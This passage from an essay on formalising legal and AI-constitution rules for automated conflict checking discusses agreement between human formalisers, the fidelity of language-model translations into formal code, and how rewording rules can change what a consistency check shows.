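Even without broad principles, people have to agree on what counts as the same variable. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, warn that members of a team will choose different terms for the same thing, and that even one person may fail to notice a synonym. Suppose one person encodes the clinic's R3 with "log the sharing" and another encodes R4 with "record the disclosure". The graph then splits into two parts, and the checker no longer finds the four-rule conflict. It reports two witness situations instead of five, and nothing in its output reveals the mistake.

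Cristani and colleagues recommend a shared glossary and guidelines for choosing variables. One guideline combines a verb with its subject and object into a single variable, such as "Mario buys arsenic". "Mario sells arsenic" would then be an unrelated variable, so the guideline partly determines how sparse the graph is.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) measured how closely two groups of four law students agreed when formalising sections of the Australian Copyright Act. It compares the results with those of an earlier experiment, in which three experienced coders formalised most of the same sections. The table gives the percentage of variables and rules that the formalisers shared, before and after researchers matched items that differed only in form or wording.

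| Formalisers | Variables | Rules | Variables, matched | Rules, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, independent | 4% | 0% | 40% | 17% |
| Earlier experiment, after agreeing on key terms | 58% | 1% | 85% | 39% |
| Students, independent | 47% | 18% | 58% | 38% |
| Students, with monitoring | 89% | 87% | 98% | 97% |

Agreeing on terms clearly helps, but the earlier coders still shared fewer than half their rules. The students agreed almost perfectly while the research team was monitoring them, so their agreement may partly reflect the team's views. It fell sharply when they worked alone, although they had also moved on to different sections. Both experiments were small, and neither compared the resulting graphs. Two encodings can share no names and still have the same treewidth, so the low percentages don't show that treewidth varies as much as the wording. To find out, several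 teams would have to formalise the same rulebook and measure the treewidth of each version.

Despite these figures, people are fairly good at recognising open-textured terms. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), 26 participants marked such terms in legal texts, and the average agreement between pairs was 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four annotators flagged much the same clauses as a group of 24. A formaliser can therefore identify which variables will need human judgement with fairly little effort.

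People can agree that a term is vague and still disagree about how it applies to a case. The legal experts who assessed contract clauses for *AGB-DE* all worked for consumer organisations, and they initially agreed on 76% of the clauses. Lawyers for the companies might have disagreed with them more often.

### How accurate are language models?

Language models can translate rules into code far faster than people can, but valid code can still have the wrong meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested this on mathematical statements, which are usually more precise than legal ones. An AI agent translated them into Lean, and 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% compiled and were also judged faithful to the original by a language model. Human reviewers attributed most of the gap to translation errors. Two later models did much better. The judge rejected 54 of their translations,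 but a review classified only four as translation errors.

A formal translation of a rule can capture one reading and omit another without any indication. Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to formalise the drink-driving sentence ten times. Every version required a threat in all cases, and ChatGPT also merged alcohol and other substances into one variable. It didn't produce the other reading even after further prompting.

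*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses two Texas statutes to test a method for checking formalised rules. A language model formalises a rule, translates the result back into English and formalises the translation. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed, so the check detects errors. But the method is limited, because a model that always resolves an ambiguity in the same way would probably pass.

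Using several models may reveal more of these ambiguities. He et al. adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. The judges were fairly small open models, and stronger ones might agree more often. Still, if models can't agree on whether a response obeys a rule, a single formalisation of that rule will leave out some plausible readings.

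### Checking a translation or checking the text

An exact solver checks every combination of rules, so it can find conflicts that arise only when four or more rules are combined. But finding no conflict proves only that the translation is conflict-free. If a translator gets 95% of rules right and its errors are independent, it will get all four rules in a conflict like the clinic's right about 81% of the time. At 57.7%, the rate for the agent in *Beyond Compilation*, that probability falls to 11%.

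Translation errors that invent conflicts are easier to deal with than those that hide conflicts, which go unnoticed. When the solver reports a conflict, it can supply a situation in which the rules conflict, and a person can compare that situation with the original text, which takes some time.

Checking the original text, as Xie and colleagues did with VeriSpec, avoids translation errors. But a language model can miss conflicts, and the result still depends on which rules are checked together.

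A solver can search the translated rules for conflicts that involve many of them, and a person or a language model can then check each witness situation against the original text. Rules about deadlines, amounts and job titles suit the solver best, while principles that require balancing need someone to read them.

Another option is to rewrite the rules to leave less to interpretation. He and colleagues had a language model reword five rules to reduce disagreement between twelve ways of reading them. One rule said that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version says that responses must not "promote or condone" either, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

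The change matters a great deal for consistency checking, though. A response that says nothing about torture arguably breaks the old rule but obeys the new one. Two of the other four rules also changed from duties to respect certain rights into prohibitions on violating them. Doing nothing obeys any number of prohibitions, so a reworded rule set may pass a consistency check only because it requires less.
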